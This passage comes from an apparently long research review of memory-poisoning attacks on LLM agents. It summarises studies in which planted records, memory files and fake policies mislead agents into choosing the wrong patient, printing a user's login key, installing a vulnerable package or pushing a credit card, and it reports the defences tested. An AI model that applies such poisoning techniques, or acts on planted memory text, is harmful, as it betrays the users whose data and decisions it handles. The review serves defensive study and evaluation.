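The attack is meant to make the agent confuse two things. In the hospital example, the agent looks up patient B when a doctor later asks about patient A. For each pair, the researchers sent 10 or 15 attack queries and measured the injection rate, which is the share of these queries for which the agent produced the false reasoning. They then sent clean queries about patient A and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of those that the agent answered with the false reasoning.

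| Agent | Injection | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, patients (GPT-4) | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records, medications (GPT-4) | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping (GPT-4) | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions (GPT-4 and GPT-4o, same averages) | 100% | 68.9% |

The shopping agent saved a task only if its user was satisfied with the result. This is a sensible way to keep mistakes out of memory, but it offers little protection when the user is the attacker.

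The shopping and exam agents started with empty memories, and the hospital agent started with four harmless records. The researchers mixed the attack queries with 30 or 50 ordinary ones, so the memories soon filled with records. However, none of the ordinary queries concerned the patient, product or term under attack, so the agent had no true record of patient A to compete with the false ones.

### Adding true records about the same patient

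In January 2026, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* re-examined MINJA on a hospital agent whose memory already held correct records. The experiment used one pair of patients, one later question and 50 versions of the attack text. In the populated condition, the memory began with six correct records, including two about the patient the attack targeted.

| Starting memory | Records retrieved | False record in context, GPT-4o-mini | Wrong patient, GPT-4o-mini | Wrong patient, Llama 3.1 8B |
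|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Up to 3 | 100% | 62% | 53% |
| Six correct records | 3 | 27% | 7% | 0% |
| Six correct records | 5 | 50% | 20% | 13% |
| Six correct records | 10 | 100% | 38% | 27% |

(The study calls the third column "injection success", but the researchers explain its fall by saying that the search picked other records, so it seems to measure retrieval. The last two rows used four attack queries instead of two, which made little difference on its own.)

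Six correct records cut the attack's success on GPT-4o-mini from 62% to about 7%. They seem to have helped partly by keeping the false records out of the search results. They probably also served as examples of how to handle the question, as the last row suggests. In that row, the memory held only ten records, from four attack queries and six correct records, so a search for ten returned everything. The agent always saw the false records but chose the wrong patient in 38% of cases, compared with 62% when it saw nothing else.

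The study is too narrow to support a general rate. Its memory search also used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, whereas the original MINJA experiments mainly searched by meaning. Edit distance favoured the correct records because they named only the real patient, as the later question did, while the false ones also named a second patient. Llama's drop to 0% is harder to interpret because the researchers cleared the memory between attacks in the empty condition but describe queries accumulating in the populated one. Records that built up during the test may partly explain the drop. The number of runs behind the GPT-4o-mini figures is also unclear, since neither 6.67% nor 26.67% is a possible share of 50 runs.

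The researchers also tried two defences together. The first checks each query and answer and assigns a trust score from 0 to 1. The second uses that score to decide what to store, lowers it as a record ages, and keeps low-scoring records out of searches. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate records, including the harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those were malicious. Every accepted record had a perfect score, so filtering searches by score would have removed none of them. Even these results may overstate how well the defence works, because part of the score came from checking the agent's answer against the correct one in the data set, which a deployed agent wouldn't have.

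Dong and colleagues had run into a similar problem when they asked GPT-4o to flag any query that looked risky. On the patient records, it flagged 123 of 135 attack queries (91%) but also 34 of 50 harmless ones (68%).

### Relevant records matter more than many records

The January paper suggests that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack. Its experiment doesn't support this, because most of those records would be about other patients.

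Dong and colleagues varied the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, using three pairs for each data set. The later effect fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the patient records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on the medication records and from 98.9% to 97.8% on the shop data. They think the patient queries were so short and alike that records about other patients could outrank the malicious ones in a search. Extra records rarely had this effect in the other two data sets.

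Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, planted a single instruction in an agent's memory about which tool to use. When the memory was otherwise clean, the instruction changed the agent's choice of tool in 97% to 100% of tests, depending on the model. When the memory also held 100 harmless records, it did so in 92% to 100% of tests. Presumably few of those records were relevant to the choice.

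Filling the memory beforehand doesn't stop an agent from storing attacks either. Torres and colleagues tested an office assistant whose memory already held five days of work, and it still stored about 98% of the attacks.

False records can lower an agent's accuracy even when its memory also holds the relevant true ones. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, by adding three plain false statements for each of 120 questions. The attacker knows what the agent is likely to be asked and can add records, but can't edit or delete any. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%, although the false statements made up 1.2% of the memory and the true ones stayed there throughout. The agent didn't give the attacker's answer to every question it newly failed, since false records can also push the true ones out of the search results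 and leave the agent without an answer.

An attacker can therefore get much the same result as an overwrite without changing any existing record. The Tuesday record stays in Mara's memory, but the search returns Thursday first, so the agent says Thursday. A tester who compares the memory before and after will find one new record and the old one intact, and will discover the problem only by questioning the agent later.

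The success rate on an empty memory therefore poorly predicts the rate on a populated one. In the January study, the empty-memory rate was about nine times too high as an estimate, while in Karunanidhi's test the true records gave little protection. The outcome depends on which records rank highest when the question is asked. A tester should at least store as many true records on the subject as the search returns, because otherwise the false record can appear in the results without outranking any of them.

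### Getting an agent to edit its own files

None of these experiments asked the agent to replace a true record. Gadgil and colleagues came closer in their initial exploration, where outside text rarely made Claude Code or Codex overwrite their own memory files, even though the workspace's rules required the agents to save anything useful immediately, without asking the user. The researchers don't report the number of attempts or the success rate, only that such attacks "do not trivially succeed".

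Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) got very different results when they tested OpenClaw in *Your Agent, Their Asset*. Across four models, their prompts changed the long-term memory file in 87.5% to 100% of attempts. For the files that describe the owner and the agent's rules, the range was 65.4% to 96.2%.

Access probably explains much of this gap. Wang and colleagues sent their prompts over Telegram, which owners use to talk to OpenClaw, so the agent had good reason to treat them as the owner's requests. Gadgil and colleagues used outside content, which an agent has more reason to distrust. The two studies also used different agents, and no study has tried both routes on the same one. The changes that Wang and colleagues describe are also mostly additions, such as an invented business habit or a contact the agent should trust, and adding a new line to an existing file is easier than persuading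 an agent that an old line is wrong.

Wang and colleagues then told the agent to be cautious about editing these files and to wait for the owner's approval. On average, this cut successful attacks from 87.0% to 5.0%. Legitimate updates also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2% depending on the model, so the agents clearly weren't telling good changes from bad ones. The drop in legitimate updates may matter less than it appears to, because the owner can still approve an update that is waiting.

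Many memory systems can't make a legitimate change reliably. *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user reports that a stored fact has changed. It counts an answer as a success only if the answer is correct and the system selected the right records, which must be up to date and free of attacks. After genuine changes, the memory systems Mem0 and A-Mem answered correctly 49% of the time but met this standard in only 7% and 11% of cases. A 4-billion-parameter model with no special training met it in 9%.

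The same test included 47 questions that an attack had targeted. A-Mem, which never deletes a note, passed on a false record for all of them. A defence called A-MemGuard did better on these questions but worse on ordinary ones, because it also discarded valid records. No existing system that Zhao and colleagues tested beat the plain model on all three of ordinary facts, changed facts and attacks. Fine-tuning the plain model on examples of changes and attacks raised its scores on all three, to 57.3%, 28.5% and 34.0%, but it still passed on a false record for 59.6% of the attacked questions.

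A low overwrite rate can therefore have two causes. The agent may recognise that a stranger has no right to change Mara's appointment, or it may be bad at changing anything. The tester can tell which by having Mara move the appointment herself.

### Text that is already in the file

In their main experiment, Gadgil and colleagues assume that the hostile text is already in a memory file, perhaps because the user copied someone else's configuration from a public repository. Their success rates therefore apply only when the text is already there. Nobody has measured how often an attacker succeeds in writing it to memory, so the success rate of the whole attack can't be calculated.

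The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. They planted text with one of three goals:

- to put code that reads and prints the user's private login key into new program files
- to install an old version of a software package with known security flaws
- to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asks about money

Each text went into the file where it would look most natural. The key text was in a file that loads automatically, while the other two were in files that the agent had to choose to open.

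In the basic test, the user gave the agent an everyday task that could trigger the planted text. In a longer test, the user gave it such a task, then an unrelated one in a new session, then another that could trigger the text. The agent's memory carried over between tasks. The researchers ran each condition ten times. The table pools results from the basic test and the first task of the longer test because the two are the same.

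| Goal | Model | First probe | Second probe | Text still in memory at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expose key | Haiku 4.5 | 14/20 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Expose key | Opus 4.7 | 0/20 | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Expose key | GPT-5.2 | 6/20 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Expose key | GPT-5.5 | 0/20 | 0/10 | 2/10 |
| Install package | Haiku 4.5 | 18/20 | 1/10 | 10/10 |
| Install package | Opus 4.7 | 16/20 | 9/10 | 10/10 |
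| Install package | GPT-5.2 | 0/20 | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Install package | GPT-5.5 | 16/20 | 1/10 | 10/10 |
| Recommend card | Haiku 4.5 | 2/20 | 0/10 | 6/10 |
| Recommend card | Opus 4.7 | 0/20 | 0/10 | 9/10 |
| Recommend card | GPT-5.2 | 8/20 | 2/10 | 5/10 |
| Recommend card | GPT-5.5 | 20/20 | 9/10 | 10/10 |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of each rate (0/10 is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%), but many of these gaps are too large to be chance. GPT-5.5 never exposed the key but recommended the card in 29 of 30 probes. Opus 4.7 refused both but usually installed the package. The goal clearly matters, although the researchers warn that each goal had its own file, so the study can't separate the effect of the goal from that of the file. The study also doesn't report how often agents do these things in a clean workspace. This hardly matters for the key, which an agent wouldn't print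 by accident, but an agent might recommend a well-known credit card anyway.

Several of the low numbers are misleading. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 rarely installed the package at the second probe because it was already installed from the first. GPT-5.2 never installed it, but it didn't recognise an attack either. In one example, it moved the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace and left the installation to the user. On the key, Haiku went from 6 of 10 in the first probe of the longer test to 10 of 10 in the second. This increase might be chance, but the researchers plausibly suggest that the first session left the harmful code in a project file and the agent then treated it as the normal way to write such files.

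Agents also did not always delete the instructions they refused. Opus 4.7 refused the key and card instructions every time but left the text in place in 19 of 20 longer runs. In one example, it warned the user about the card rule, advised deleting it and asked for permission. Asking is arguably correct, since the file belongs to the user, but if the user doesn't reply, a weaker model may later load the same file. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 usually deleted the key text and wrote a safety rule in its place without being asked. This helps when they are right about the attack, but an agent that wrongly deleted a real preference would be silently altering its memory unless it told the user.

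In the last set of tests, the researchers used two different goals in one sequence. Opus had the lowest average success rate, 18.3%, and the highest rate of keeping both texts, 93.3%. GPT-5.2 had a similar success rate, 22.5%, but kept both texts in only 23.3% of runs. Opus installed the package in 7 or 8 runs out of 10 when the package probe came first, but in none when it followed the key probe. The researchers suspect that the key probe, a more blatant attack, made Opus more likely to resist the next one. Running several probes without resetting the memory may therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

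### Harder goals and the need for a baseline

Planted text has much less effect when the goal is less specific. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) planted memory files that presented safety checks in code as bad engineering. They tested two agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with two open models, on 36 programming tasks. The planted file was the only memory file in the project, so no genuine instructions competed with it.

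The files changed the share of secure programs by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. In 30 of 204 comparisons of the same task with and without a file, only one of the two programs was secure, and half of those secure programs were written with the file. This looks like ordinary variation between runs. The files could still have a real effect, since the researchers couldn't distinguish a shift of fewer than six tasks from chance.

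Gadgil and colleagues counted specific acts that the planted text requested, such as installing a package. A security flaw, by contrast, can result from many small choices, and coding agents produce flaws even without an attack. If Santos de Moura and colleagues had tested only with the planted files, they might have blamed those files for every insecure program.

The agents also differed in what they told the user. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages, and in one it explained that it had left out safety checks because of the file's instructions. OpenCode rarely mentioned the file outside its reasoning. In 18 sessions, an agent called the file an attack in its reasoning, but it mentioned the file in only four of the final messages. Recognising the attack did not reliably protect the code. Compared with the run without a file, three of those 18 programs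 had become insecure and two had become secure.

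## Experiments on how a claim comes to look like a genuine memory

An agent can distrust a planted claim only if its memory shows where the claim came from. Most memory systems rewrite what they save, which can remove both the source of a claim and any doubt expressed about the claim.

### How "an email says Thursday" becomes "Thursday"

Here is how the false appointment might pass through the memory of Mara's agent.

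| Step | What the text says | What the rewriting dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | An email from an unknown sender says the dentist's appointment is on Thursday | Nothing yet |
| Extraction | The dentist's appointment is on Thursday | The email and its sender |
| Summarising | Mara has the dentist on Thursday and a team lunch on Friday | The line between what a stranger wrote and what Mara said |
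| Merging with the old record | Mara moved her dentist's appointment from Tuesday to Thursday | Any sign that two people disagreed |

The last record describes something Mara never did. No step looks careless, because a memory writer is supposed to produce short notes that fit together.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, call this process laundering. They count a claim as laundered if the stored memory presents outside content as the user's own history, an established procedure or something the user confirmed. On office and banking tasks adapted from the AgentDojo benchmark, their memory writers laundered at least 95.8% of the hostile claims.

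With one small writer, Qwen2.5-3B, the laundering rate was 99.0%, but the agent carried out the attacker's action in only 8.3% of cases. A tester who counted only harmful actions would have called this memory fairly safe, even though nearly every planted claim in it looked as if it had come from the user.

These rates come from memory writers that were told to write helpful notes but were not told to keep track of sources. The rates show what happens by default, and a more careful prompt might lower them.

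### Hearsay that becomes fact

A memory can also drop the doubt originally expressed in a claim. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied this with an agent that decides who may open company files. The agent can grant a request, deny it or pass it to a person. One employee may only view files, but the agent's memory wrongly lists her as having administrator clearance.

Kwon first put the false claim directly into the agent's prompt, without any memory system, and varied the wording. The table shows the share of 72 requests that each model wrongly granted. The highest possible share is about 81%, because the false clearance made no difference to the remaining requests.

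| How the memory puts the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a plain fact | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| As a user's statement | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Naming a source made little difference, except with Haiku. Some expressions of doubt made a large difference, but "reportedly" hardly helped, even though a careful summariser might use that word for a claim from an email. Sonnet mentioned that the claim was unverified in 18 of 19 explanations for granting a request based on such a claim. GPT-5.4, a newer model, wrongly granted only 5% of requests when the claim was hearsay of various kinds, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

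Kwon then passed false claims through two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which extract facts from conversations, and through a control that saves every message word for word. The claims were stored as fact, with no record of who had made them, 100% of the time in both products and 0% of the time in the control.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The control saves a speaker's label with each message, so it scores 0% automatically. The messages that Kwon gave the two products also stated the false clearance as a plain fact, so they contained no explicit doubt to remove. The test shows that the products left out who made the claim, which is a different fault from turning a rumour into a fact. The word-for-word copy also protected only one of the five models, Sonnet, which stopped granting the requests. The other four granted as many requests with it as with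 the rewritten memories.

A smaller test of a third product, Zep, did use doubtful claims about 12 fictional people. Zep never turned a "probably" into a fact, but it removed the source from all 12 claims that had one and turned 11 of 12 rumours into plain facts. It also kept the original messages, so a careful agent could still have checked them.

False records can also arise without an attacker. Kwon wrote ordinary conversations in which the employee really had been an administrator but had since lost that clearance. When the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated the record and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem. So a tester who finds a confidently worded false record can't assume an attack put it there.

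Kwon tried four remedies:

- Adding an "unverified" tag to the stored fact reduced wrong grants from 72% to an average of 38% with mem0 and 37% with LangMem. The tag sits beside a sentence that still sounds certain, and the models often ignored it.
- Telling the agent not to trust the memory stopped the wrong grants. But the agent then passed every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.
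- Telling the memory writer to keep any doubt in the original message cut wrong grants from 45% to 10% on doubtful claims. It left confident statements as they were, so the agent could still act on them.
- Giving the agent a staff directory to check reduced wrong grants to zero on the three models tested, without passing any requests to a person. The directory was always right, which a real one might not be.

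The third remedy looks like good practice for any memory system, but it can't stop an attacker who simply sounds certain.

### Stores that keep claims attached to their sources

If a memory records that a claim came from a stranger, the agent has a chance to treat it as a claim rather than a fact. Spencer tested this with 14 fictional users. A program first wrote the facts of each user's life, and a language model then turned them into chats and emails, so the true answer to every question was known in advance. Each user also received a planted false claim, and the agent failed if it later repeated that claim as fact.

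One memory system stored facts as a graph of linked records and kept anything a third party said attributed to that person. It asserted none of the 14 false claims, each tested in three runs. An agent that read the entire transcript did equally well, because the transcript showed who had written each message. Two systems that condensed the history into a summary document each failed on 2 of the 14 claims.

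The difference between none and two could be due to chance, or to differences in how the systems searched and wrote their memories. In another test, with six planted emails of varying plausibility, the system with the graph asserted none of the claims and the one with a flat store of facts asserted three. These results fit the idea that keeping sources helps, but all the probes were fixed and followed similar templates. Even with no failures in 14 probes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%.

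Keeping sources didn't appear to reduce accuracy much. The graph answered 93.2% of ordinary questions correctly over a short history, compared with 94.2% for one of the summary documents. After nine weeks of history the graph was much more accurate, mainly because the summary had a length limit and had dropped old material. Reading the whole transcript was accurate too, but the amount of text to read grows with every message.

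One false claim still got through, by way of an event record. The memory correctly noted that the user had received a notice about a charge, but the agent then treated the charge as real. Mara's agent could make the same mistake with an accurate record that she received an email about a Thursday appointment. If it tells her about the appointment without mentioning the email, the source is lost in the answer rather than in the stored record, so a tester who checks only the record would miss the error.

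Distrusting every third party would avoid this, but the agent would then fail to answer some questions it has the evidence for. Spencer gave a model the complete history to check that the questions were answerable, and it failed 5 of 220. In those five, the only evidence was something a third party had written, such as a relative's email, and the model declined to state it as a fact. Spencer removed the five questions, so the accuracy scores leave out some of the errors caused by being too suspicious.

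Spencer also tried blocking certain kinds of content no matter who sent it. This stopped a payment demand that appeared to come from a known contact and let through a relative's message about a change of venue. The rule would be sensible for invoices but wouldn't catch a false appointment.

### A true statement about the wrong person

An agent can know who wrote a message and still mistake whom it is about. Suppose another agent publicly posts that its user, Tom, prefers evening appointments. Mara's agent reads the post and saves "the user prefers evening appointments". The post was true and named the right author, but Mara's agent now has a false memory about her.

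*Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of mistake on a simulated social network for agents. Hostile posts reported a preference for a particular tool, and every post kept a correct label showing which agent had published it. The researchers gave the victim's agent everyday requests with ten tools to choose from. Across five memory systems and six models, the agent chose the attacker's tool 92.4% of the time on average. A version of the attack that was also designed to make the agent hand over private information succeeded 69.6% of the time.

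The researchers looked more closely at three of the memory systems, checking whose preference each stored record described and how often the agent chose the attacker's tool when it retrieved such a record.

| | Mem0 | A-MEM | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored as the victim's own preference | 78.1% | 75.7% | 99.0% |
| Stored as the victim's, but naming the other agent | 3.6% | 15.8% | 0% |
| Stored correctly | 18.3% | 8.6% | 1.0% |
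| Tool chosen after retrieving a record of the first kind | 95.0% | 95.6% | 92.7% |
| Tool chosen after retrieving a correct record | None retrieved | 9.1% | 8.5% |

With a correct record, the agent chose the attacker's tool about as often as if it had picked one of the ten at random, so the damage came almost entirely from the mistake about whose preference it was. Records in A-MEM's middle category still mentioned the other agent, but with them the agent chose the attacker's tool 90% of the time.

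The memory writers seem to have misinterpreted the posts, not just recorded them badly. When the researchers asked them to label each record as about "my owner" or "other", Mem0 chose "my owner" for 92.4% of the records, and A-MEM and Hindsight chose it for all of them.

Adding a reminder before each memory update cut the attack's average success rate across the five systems from 94.3% to 32.4%, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent's model. The reminder named the current user and the publisher, and stated that the post was about somebody else's user. The rate fell to 6.4% on A-MEM but only to 57.3% on MemOS. The researchers ran this test once, with 110 requests per system, and the attacker didn't adapt to the reminder.

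Testers therefore need to check both who made a claim and whom it is about. Looking for contradictions in the memory wouldn't be enough, since Mara may never have mentioned what time of day she prefers.

### A planted policy and who gets the blame

A claim can gain authority by looking official. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) planted fake company policies in a memory shared by three agents that wrote business reports together. Each policy encouraged the agents to include an identifier, such as a customer number, that real data rules would have excluded.

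In 59 of the 65 cases that met the study's criteria, the agent cited the planted document as an authority in its reasoning before complying. The agents were trying to follow the rules but had the wrong ones. They ran on five fairly small open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the document raised the violation rate by an average of 51 to 69 percentage points compared with control runs.

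The measured harm depends heavily on the method. The researchers found a forbidden identifier in 19% of outputs using a text search, and the figure rose to 88% when they added a judge model. They explain that many outputs conveyed the identifier without naming it. That may be right, but a privacy officer would probably want to see some of those outputs before accepting the higher figure.

Two of the four safety classifiers passed everything. The other two flagged 20% and 30% of the finished reports, and one of them also flagged 14% of the documents at upload. These results contradict the paper's summary, which states that none of the four detected anything. Still, 54 of the 70 documents tested got past all four classifiers at every stage. This poor result is not surprising, since the classifiers were given neither the company's data rules nor the reasoning in which the agents cited the planted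 policy.

The study's best-known claim is that people will blame the model for failures caused by a planted document and retrain it, leaving the document in place. The researchers call this the misattribution gap. They gave 64 such failures to three automated methods for finding out what went wrong in a group of agents.

| Method | Blamed the model | Blamed the memory | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
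| Reading the whole log at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Narrowing down the log by binary search | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Going through the log step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The widely quoted result of 64 out of 64 comes from only one of the three methods. Across all three, half of the verdicts blamed the model. No method was good at finding the real cause, so the worry is reasonable. However, because the study included no human investigators, it can't show what a company would conclude or that the company would respond by retraining.

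Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish a poisoned memory from a badly trained model. The proof compares session logs and assumes that nothing in them reveals that the document was planted. But an investigator could also run the same model with an empty memory. This would usually separate the two explanations, because a badly trained model would still break the rule.

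The researchers' own diagnostic method works in much the same way. It removes one stored document at a time, reruns the agents and checks whether the violation stops. The method identified the planted document in 21 of 24 attack scenarios where the violation could be reproduced, and it flagged no document in 14 harmless scenarios. Rerunning the agents is slow when a memory is large, but it is far less work than retraining a model that has nothing wrong with it.

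### Labels that survive rewriting

All these studies support tracking sources, but they differ on where to record the source and what the system should do with that information.

The simplest place to record a claim's source is the text of the memory itself, as in "according to an email". Xu and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's high-risk action.

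| Test and memory writer | No defence | Filter for source notes after an ordinary summary | Source written into the memory | Separate label and a check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases, Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Invented cases, Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo cases, Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 8.3% | 21.9% | 0% |

Filtering after the summary had no effect because the source was already missing. Writing the source into the memory didn't help either, and the attack succeeded more often in two of the three tests. This may be because, as Kwon's results suggest, a model can read "an email says" and still act on the rest of the sentence.

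In the last column, the platform keeps the label outside the text, where the memory writer can't change it. The label follows one rule. A claim can have no more authority than the least trusted source it depends on:

authority(claim) ≤ min(authority(source₁), …, authority(sourceₙ))

The system applies this rule to each claim rather than to a whole record. If a summary combines Mara's claim about lunch on Friday with a stranger's claim about a Thursday appointment, each claim keeps the authority of its source. Only a recorded event, such as Mara confirming the change herself, can raise a claim's authority, so rewording it has no effect. Before a payment, deletion or other risky action, the system checks whether the claims behind it have enough authority.

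The zeros in the table were guaranteed if the program worked, because the system blocks every risky action that lacks the user's confirmation, and every attack in the test lacked it. The tests with faulty labels are more informative. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When 20% of the source labels were missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81.4%.

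*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a similar rule, but a claim can also gain authority if at least two independent trusted sources support it. Repeating a claim in several emails doesn't count. Louck used a computer to check every state of a small model of the system, with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and found none that allowed an unauthorised action.

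In experiments with eight language models, laundered claims often got past defences that judged a memory by its content or its recorded history, but none got past Louck's rule. The rule also worked with Mem0, despite Mem0's rewriting. The attack succeeded in 48 of 96 runs without the rule and in none with it, and the agent performed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions either way. Those actions had trusted support, but a true claim made only by an outsider would have needed the user's confirmation. Neither study measured how quickly users would tire of confirming claims.

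Passing a label on to derived text is as important as assigning it. Ahad and colleagues stored an "external" label with each uploaded document and removed instructions from labelled documents before the agents read them. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks. The researchers acknowledge that if an agent summarises such a document, the system labels the summary as internal. Any claim repeated in the summary then loses its external label, which is the problem the inheritance rule is meant to solve.

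Bu and colleagues say existing provenance defences don't cover their attack, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Although the labels were correct, the memory writers had to interpret them, and nothing limited what a claim from another agent could do. A rule like Louck's might have stopped the agent from sending private data, since the instruction came from outside, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the agent from describing Tom's preference as Mara's.

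### When the agent should decline to say something

The rules about authority protect actions such as payments and deletions, but many false memories affect only the agent's answers. Louck says the defence doesn't stop untrusted claims from biasing what an agent tells its user. If Mara asks when her dentist appointment is, the agent doesn't need permission to say "Thursday", and she may miss the appointment if the day is wrong.

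Spencer proposes a check when the agent answers. If only a third party supports a claim, the agent doesn't assert it but may show it as unverified. Spencer has built a first version into a software library called Veracium. The experiments described here don't measure how well this check works, but they do show a need for it. When the most accurate memory system in the study got an answer wrong over the longer histories, it stated something false 93.9% of the time and almost never admitted that it didn't know.

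An agent that declines to assert a claim can still report it. For example, it can tell Mara, "You told me Tuesday, but an email from an address I don't recognise says Thursday." That gives her what she needs whether or not the dentist's office really moved her appointment. To answer this way, the agent has to keep both claims in memory, along with the source of each and the person each is about, and state the source when it speaks.

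## Experiments on induced contradiction and on checks for it

If an agent's memory lists the same appointment on both Tuesday and Thursday, the agent could tell the user about both records, or it could give only one, and not the same one every time. Researchers have studied how attackers can plant such conflicts and whether a system can catch a false record before saving it.

### Two routes to a contradiction

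In most studies, researchers plant a false record beside a true one in the agent's memory, but a contradiction can also start in conversation. For example, someone may falsely tell the agent that it said "Thursday" the day before. If the agent agrees, its answer contradicts its record, and if it then saves what it agreed to, its memory contradicts itself too. Only people who can talk to the agent can cause this. With a personal agent, that is mostly the user, who may have misremembered, but anyone can insist to a shop's chatbot that it promised a refund.

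When both records are in memory, the wording of a question can determine which one the agent uses. The table shows what might happen if the search returns only close matches.

| Mara's question | Records the search returns | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When is my dentist's appointment? | Both | Tuesday, Thursday or both |
| What am I doing on Thursday? | Thursday | The dentist |
| Am I free on Tuesday? | Tuesday | No, the dentist |

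The last two answers contradict each other, although each follows from the record its search returned. The model could not detect the conflict because it never received both records at once. A broader search might return both every time, but then the model would have to choose between them.

### When the newest record wins

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested what happens when a memory system settles conflicts by keeping the newest version and that version comes from an attacker. A simulated office assistant worked through 60 sessions on each of six models. The user gave it details such as a supplier's payment account, and some outside documents later gave different details. Every five sessions, the system merged records on the same topic and kept the newest value, so a contradiction in the memory lasted at most five sessions before only the false value remained.

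The table shows how often a planted false value later led to a wrong action when the system had no defence. Each rate is based on 50 planted values.

| Model | User had given a different value | User had given no value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 42% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20% | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 22% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 0% |

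On five of the six models, the attack worked less often when the user had already given the true value. Some requests may have come before the next merge, while the model could still see both values.

The models chose between values far better when labels showed whether each came from a trusted or untrusted record. They chose the trusted record in all 990 cases where they saw both kinds and used one of them. They could still go wrong after a trusted record was merged with an untrusted one, because the merged record was labeled untrusted and there was no trusted record left to choose.

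### A false record retrieved with a true one

In *ER-MIA*, Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026) added false records to two memory systems, A-MEM and Mem0, that already held the true ones. They used LoCoMo, a benchmark of long two-person conversations with questions about what was said.

In one example, the search returned two records about a woman called Gina. One gave the date she launched an advertising campaign, and the other was a planted instruction to deny that there had ever been a campaign. When the model received only the true record, it gave the correct date. When it received both, it replied that there was no information about Gina launching a campaign, which contradicted the true record it had received.

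The study measures lost accuracy rather than counting such contradictions. It uses the F1 score, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. F1 falls when the agent denies an event, but also when it gives some other wrong answer or says it doesn't know. The table shows how much the average F1 score fell, relative to its level without an attack, when the agent ran on Llama 3.2 3B.

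| What the researchers added | A-MEM | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm orders to deny a topic | −27% | −72% |
| False versions of stored facts | −10% | −50% |
| Stored facts with their words shuffled | −6% | −38% |
| One false answer for each test question | −40% | −44% |

The row for shuffled words is a useful control because shuffling a sentence doesn't add a believable false claim. Shuffling still lowered Mem0's score by more than a third. Much of the drop caused by false versions may therefore have come from clutter in the search results, and only part of it from the model treating the false claims as true.

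In A-MEM, false versions of stored facts did little harm, but false answers to the test questions cut the score by 40%. Piehl and colleagues explain that the search is likely to return these false answers because they closely match the wording of the question. An attacker who can guess what Mara will ask is therefore more dangerous than one who only knows what is in her memory.

Retrieving more records didn't help against the attack. On Mem0, going from 10 records per question to 30 raised the F1 score from 23.6% to 25.6% without an attack, but lowered it from 11.3% to 10.4% when the memory held false versions of facts. Even with 10 records, at least one planted record reached the model for 99.8% of questions.

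The researchers don't report how often the true record was also retrieved. This matters because Mem0 uses a language model to decide whether a new record should replace or delete an old one, and the researchers suggest that it may have changed or deleted true records. If it did, some of the wrong answers came from a memory that was consistent but wrong.

The experiment also can't show how much the order of records matters, because the false records always came after the true ones. Reversing the order in half of the attempts would show whether the agent prefers the newer record or the false one.

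### False memories about general knowledge

Sakib and Das (2026), in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, tested an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about machine learning, cybersecurity and networking. They put false or misleading information into its memory through earlier conversations, then asked the same questions again and counted how many answers changed. The table gives the number of changed answers for each model, calculated from the published percentages.

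| Model | Changed answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1 of 266 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 of 266 | 1.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 of 266 | 7.5% |
| Phi-3 14B | 57 of 266 | 21.4% |

(These add up to 83 changes in 1,064 answers, or 7.80%. The text of the paper gives the same percentage but says 82.)

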